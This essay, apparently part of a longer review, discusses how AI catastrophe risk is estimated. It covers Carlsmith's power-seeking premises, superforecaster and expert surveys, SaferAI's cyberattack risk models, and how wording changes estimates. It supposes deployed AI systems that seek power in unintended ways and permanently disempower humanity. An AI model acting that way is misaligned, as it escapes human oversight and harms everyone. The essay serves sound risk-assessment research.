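| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
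| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's doubts differ from premise to premise. On premise 2, he thought collections of specialised programs might do the work without any single system that plans. On premise 3, he thought training might remove most power-seeking and testing would catch many of the remaining problems. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still regain control after a disaster of that size.

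He didn't trust the 5% much. When he put low and then high values into every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about.

### Where the forecasters disagreed

The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform. The medians come from everyone's last forecast in May 2023, as Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

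Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave similar probabilities of reaching the trillion-dollar disaster, 14% and 10% respectively. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did. But they gave such a disaster only a 5% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree on premise 6, but he regards it as largely an ethical question because it concerns how bad a future without human control would be. If the superforecasters had used his 95% instead of their 40%, the product of their probabilities would be 0.5%. He hardly changed his own estimate in response to theirs, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because their accuracy on long-run questions is unproven.

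Twelve other reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They disagreed about steps throughout the argument. Two of them arrived at 2% for nearly opposite reasons, which their overall estimates alone would not have shown. One gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but thought disaster likely if people built dangerous ones. The other put feasibility at 90%, but saw only a 10% chance that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage.

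### Does splitting push the estimate down?

Critics of such chains warn of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every added step lowers the final estimate. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 90% can't give a ten-step event more than a 35% chance, even if every step is sure to happen.

People may also fail to account for how much they would have learned by the time they reached a later step. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a disaster takes three steps. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is easy. Before anything happens, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, which raises the probability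 of the second step to 68%. If the second step also happens, the probability of the third rises to 76%. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or 26%, more than twice the 12.5% estimate. Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 are open to this mistake, since all three depend on how hard AI is to control.

Carlsmith also accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, because other routes could lead to the same outcome. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

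Some models instead start from the possible routes to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain, in which every condition must hold, with an argument by Nate Soares in which any one of several conditions is enough for disaster. Listing many routes can raise an estimate, just as listing many steps can lower it. Someone who lists 20 independent routes and never gives any of them a probability below 2% will put the chance of disaster at 33% or more, even if every route is impossible.

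Carlsmith replies to the critics that a single overall probability can hide the same steps. Someone might say 30% without splitting the question. If she accepts that all six premises must be true and has no other route in mind, her steps must average about 82% each. She may well believe that, but neither she nor anyone else can check until she writes the steps down. This is a sound defense of splitting as a way to examine a belief, but it doesn't show that multiplying the steps gives a more accurate forecast than her 30%.

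To check his estimate, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The short version should have given a slightly higher probability than the long one, since it no longer requires strong incentives, but the difference is too small to matter. The check is weak because he already knew his first answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

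Forecasters who are uncertain about the steps must also choose whether to report the median or the average of the results. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates carries this uncertainty through a chain of conditional probabilities, gets a best estimate of 1.6%, and argues that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of each of two steps is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, independently of the other. Multiplying the two chances gives four equally likely results of 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 25%, with a median of 0.5% and an average of 6.5%. The median describes a typical case, and it helps to know that nearly all the risk comes from one case in four. But her probability that the disaster happens is the average, so the average is the number to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

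### Cyberattacks, step by step

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so a model of cyberattacks can start from records, which a model of AI takeover can't. SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, and its collaborators modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has the same form:

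expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each attack 50 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by a fifth, the expected damage would roughly double, to about $104 million.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances that its stages succeed. The modellers take these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. They assume that an attack works only if every included tactic does, and ask for the chance that each tactic succeeds given that the one before it did.

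The researchers first estimated every factor without AI, using past incidents and expert review. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. An attack scenario with ten factors and five difficulty levels requires 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons.

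The nine cybersecurity experts who followed the IDEA procedure did this only for ransomware attacks on small firms. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own account of the project, the work on that scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used five personas run on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement, and SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

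### How far the experts' answers differed

Experts can disagree about even a single step. In SaferAI's earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, two panels estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with AI's help, given a 25% chance without it. *Scalable Delphi*, which reran the study with language models, reports that the two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A gap of that size matters much more when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If one panel said 40% and the other 57% for each of five steps, the results would be about 1% and 6%.

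In the ransomware study, the nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing it. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

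The ransomware study also produced a clear case of the conditioning mistake. The instructions gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about victims who pay, but when *Scalable Delphi* repeated the study, four of the five personas on each of two language models started from $165,000, the product of those two numbers. If a risk model then multiplied by the 30% again, its expected ransom would be less than a third of the correct value. Clearer wording brought one language model within 6% of the human median and the other to between about 1 and 1.7 times that median.

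*Scalable Delphi* also measured how much the personas' answers varied. Personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points per task before they saw one another's answers and by 0.5 points afterwards. Identical personas on different language models still differed by 4.4 points.

### From ranges to a result

To combine the ranges, SaferAI's modellers fit a curve to each expert's answer for each factor. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Using one expert per calculation means that someone who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic in the result. Mixing experts within a calculation would cancel out some of their disagreement and make the result look too certain.

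The distribution for the human experts was very skewed, with a mean above the 75th percentile. A few high estimates can cause this.

A wide range can also raise the average of a single factor. For quantities, the modellers use a curve whose average is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

With a minimum of 10 attackers, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 300, the average is 65. Lowering only the maximum, to 40, reduces the average to about 22.

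This helps explain why expected damage was, oddly, lower with current AI than with none in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large firms. The language model's rationale was that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

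The ranges also leave out errors in the models' structure. SaferAI treats the main factors as independent and holds defences constant. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic pointed out that profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses lead firms to improve their defences. SaferAI agreed that leaving out such reactions was probably the models' biggest drawback. SaferAI also hadn't yet checked the models against real incidents.

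That check would be even harder for biological weapons, for which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same kind of chain. There have been few attacks to count, so the estimates would rest mainly on panels of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places SaferAI's work in a small set of publications that the field is building on, so there are few rival models to compare it with.

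### Comparing split and unsplit estimates

The best test of whether splitting a risk into steps lowers estimates is to ask the same people for both a stepwise and a direct estimate. Good Judgment asked each superforecaster in its survey whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a significantly different answer from estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary quotes the question but doesn't tally the answers.

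The summary reports that the superforecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for each premise. This gap doesn't necessarily show the fallacy, because it could appear even if everyone multiplied correctly and believed the result. The median of people's products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One says 80% and 10%, another 10% and 80%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%, but the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

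Nine of the 12 other reviewers gave figures for all six premises as well as an overall estimate. For eight of them, the overall estimate closely matches the product of the six figures, probably because they calculated it that way, so their estimates don't provide a separate test. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo. His six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. That fits his complaint that many-stage arguments push estimates down, though he may also have been counting routes that the six premises don't cover.

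SaferAI and its critic also disagreed about whether to split up estimates of damage from cyberattacks. The critic guessed that experts would be more accurate if they were given a description of an AI model and asked for the total yearly damage. He also argued that if experts agree on each narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combine the answers. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting improved estimates, but conceded that they might not apply here. Experiments on general-knowledge questions have had mixed results. SaferAI wants to try both methods but hadn't, because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

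Experts can also estimate the probability of an outcome directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports experts' estimates of the chance that at least one worm attack would do $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. Direct estimates don't show which step to defend, which is one of SaferAI's main reasons for splitting risks into steps. But cyberattacks cause losses every year, so researchers could eventually score both direct and step-by-step estimates against those losses. For Carlsmith's question, they could measure only how far the two kinds of estimate differ.

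## How question wording and answer format change the estimates

The same forecasters can give different estimates when organisers split a question into steps, move the threshold for a "catastrophe", or ask for odds instead of a percentage. The last two changes have both shifted estimates much further than months of debate did.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The table compares the definitions in the main studies. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and the last row comes from the survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The probabilities are medians, except those from the Delphi study, which are means.

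| Study and sample | What AI has to cause | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters | Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2100 | 0.01%; 2.1% |
| 2022 tournament, 32 AI experts | The same | 2030; 2100 | 0.35%; 12% |
| LEAP, experts (339 in its first waves) | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2100 | 0.3%; 5% |
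| LEAP, experts | An event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi, 272 experts (34 to 163 per risk) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
| 2023 project, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants | Extinction or a lasting collapse | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
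| 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% to 10% |

The Delphi panel's highest figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, is about 60 times the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that their threshold was far lower, at a million deaths compared with about 800 million in the tournament.

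LEAP shows that definitions alone can produce a gap of this size, because the same experts answered for two thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming the smaller event happens, they saw a one-in-four chance of it by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% gives roughly 16%, about 50 times the 0.3% they gave the larger catastrophe by 2030. (Multiplying medians is only approximate.)

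The death threshold can't explain why the Delphi figures are so high, though. LEAP's smaller event requires only 50 deaths and can involve any kind of AI risk, so its probability should be higher than that of a million deaths from one risk. Yet LEAP's 16% is lower than the Delphi figures for several single risks. The Delphi study also counted intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, which probably account for some of the difference. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas the Delphi experts may have added up harm over five years. The Delphi study's use of means and its panel of volunteers may also have raised its figures.

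The Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe is easier to reach than it looks. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progressed slowly. On that path, reported losses from 2026 to 2030 would total about $170 billion. An expert who added up those losses and attributed most of them to AI would consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who imagined a single huge theft would not.

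The scale also puts a $100 billion loss at the same level as a million deaths. That equates to $100,000 per death, far less than the value governments of rich countries usually place on a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that a lasting dictatorship might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths. A $50 billion loss fits no level on the scale, since "severe" stops at $10 billion.

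Comparisons are safest within one study, where the same people answer both questions. Between studies, the tournament and LEAP are the best match, because their definitions are nearly identical and their figures differ mainly because of who answered and when. Their experts gave almost the same figures for 2030, but the tournament's experts were forecasting eight years ahead and LEAP's only four and a half, so LEAP's figure implies about 50% more risk per year.

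The tournament and Delphi estimates can be checked for consistency even though they define catastrophe differently. An AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity (the tournament's definition) also kills over a million people (the Delphi's), so nobody can coherently think the first more likely than the second by the same date. The tournament's figures are low and the Delphi's are high, so they don't contradict each other. The researchers' 5% can't be ranked against either in this way, because it covers permanent disempowerment, which AI could cause without killing many people.

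### Tasks, occupations and years

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had not released the 2024 results by October 2025, and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question. A large difference between the answers to different versions is therefore due to the version rather than the people.

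Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. In 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. In the first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 50% date for all occupations was 122 years away, also much later than the date for all tasks.

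If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date for occupations by saying that automating all labour also requires companies to adopt the technology. But respondents had explicit instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored those instructions, or thought that a job involves more than its separate tasks.

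The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in general does. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the wording.

The answer format also changes the estimates. Some respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others give the chance that it will happen within certain numbers of years. In the 2016 round, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task at a median of 40 years away. But respondents who gave the chance of this happening within 40 years had a median answer of 30%. Anyone comparing two surveys therefore needs to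 know which format each used.

Even the name of a milestone doesn't reliably identify what is being forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses "HLMI" for two things. One is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a much easier milestone.

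For extinction, wording made less difference. The 2023 survey had three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% with no deadline, 5% within the next 100 years, and 10% for a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability should be no higher than the total. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance under all three wordings. These answers are good evidence that many researchers are not confident that AI will be safe, but their inconsistency shows that the exact number means little. AI Impacts also acknowledges that many respondents may have had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

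### A vote share or a probability

There was a dispute about what the answers in LEAP's first wave measured. The organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would at that time choose each one as the best match for reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced these figures as the chances of each scenario.

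Critics objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose Ana is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. Ben sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to do so. Both should predict a 23% share for "rapid", although Ana sees no chance that most panelists will choose it.

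To recover a probability, one would also need to know how well panelists would recognise each scenario. Write p for the chance of rapid progress. If 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" when it was correct and 10% would choose it when it wasn't, the expected share is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An answer of 23% would then imply a probability of about 16%.

One of the panel's organisers defended the original wording as an intersubjective forecast, the method the institute had used in the 2022 tournament. No measurement could settle which scenario had come true, so a future vote gives the organisers a result to score forecasts against. This justifies asking experts to predict a vote share, but not reporting that share as a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its report. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, carries the same correction and now gives 23% as the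 share of panelists whom experts expect to choose the rapid scenario. One critic thought that titotal, who had earlier found errors in the *AI 2027* model, had played an important part in the change.

Another objection was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less progress still had to predict votes for the same three scenarios. The organiser replied that "best matching" covers slower futures, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both points are reasonable, but we still can't tell from the answers how many experts expected very little progress. Labelling the least ambitious option "slow" may also have made it look like a minimum.

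The dispute has less effect on LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, because in the ninth wave panelists gave probabilities for the catastrophe itself under each scenario. But a combined forecast also requires a probability for each scenario. The experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise the combined risk by 0.8 percentage points.

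### Asking for very small probabilities

In their 2023 report on the tournament, Karger and colleagues tested how answer format affects estimates of small probabilities. Respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the chances of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. By comparison, the initial estimates of the sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 project differed 250-fold.

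Neither answer seems to be a considered belief. People who have never thought about extinction may write 5% as a familiar way to say "unlikely". But 1 in 15 million is about 600 times lower than the 0.004% that superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave for extinction from natural causes alone. It is also 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the examples, so the examples may have pulled answers down. Since the organisers changed the format and added examples at the same time, we can't tell from the test which mattered more. A better test would have four groups, with and without examples in each format.

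AI Impacts doubts that this effect undermines its own median of 5%. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they believed the chance was tiny. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. It also says it knows of only one experiment that found such a large shift.

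The argument about whole numbers deals with rounding, but not with people who have no number in mind and choose one that sounds small. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also had a median estimate of 5%. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result, but we would also expect it if 5% were a default answer. The higher estimates among people who had thought more don't rule out that explanation, since worry may have led them to think about the subject.

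Organisers could reduce the problem by showing each respondent her answer in both formats before she submits it. Someone who wrote 5% would see "1 in 20" and could decide whether she meant it. This would catch careless answers, but researchers would need many rare events with known outcomes to establish which format produces more accurate ones. One of LEAP's organisers wrote in 2025 that the panel includes tests of framing, which should at least show how much framing shifts its members' answers.

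### Belief and plausibility

Even a carefully chosen probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes dividing a judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). From these he calculates

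belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Belief measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. For a die with one star, two blank faces and three unknown faces, the belief in rolling a star is 1/6, the plausibility is 4/6 and the probability is 1/3.

Lohn applies this to each camp's initial forecasts in the 2023 project. The table shows how the two camps could have had equally strong evidence for a catastrophe.

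| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this case, the camps would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn made up these inputs to illustrate a possibility. He thinks the real camps probably differed in belief too, because the worried participants offered evidence for catastrophe, such as cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct.

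The example also shows a weakness of the formula, because the probability depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers when ignorance is very high. If the worried group's N rose from 0.0015 to 0.0045, its probability would fall from 25% to 10%, although its ignorance would still be 99.5%. Another common formula splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It would give the sceptics 25% and the worried group 50%, so the change of formula alone would shrink the gap between them from 250-fold to twofold.

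Combining experts' judgements requires more choices. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If they are instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%.

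The same two statements can therefore produce a combined belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is unlikely if they have read the same articles about AI. For experts who share evidence, he suggests a method closer to averaging.

### The case for one number

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. His main aim is to communicate uncertainty better. Ordinary scoring rules grade a single probability, which forecasters have long practice in giving. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility might be less accurate because forecasters have less practice with them, though he thinks they could be more accurate if people find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of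 a claim. He knew of no study that had tried this approach for AI risk.

Decisions also tend to require one number. Suppose a treaty would certainly prevent a catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe. To minimize expected cost, a government should sign if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. With a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85%, the probability could be on either side of 1%, but the government still has to sign or refuse, and either way it acts as if the probability were on one side. AI Impacts similarly argues for surveying researchers on the grounds that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, usually unstated ones.

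How little an adviser knows matters more when a government can wait or pay for research. Two advisers might both put the risk at 25%, one because she thinks she understands the odds and the other because she knows almost nothing. They should agree about signing the treaty today, but the second has more reason to fund research first, because new evidence could change her estimate a lot. She can convey this without belief functions by saying how much she expects her probability to change within a few years and what would change it. Participants in the 2023 project did this when they gave conditional forecasts for their cruxes.
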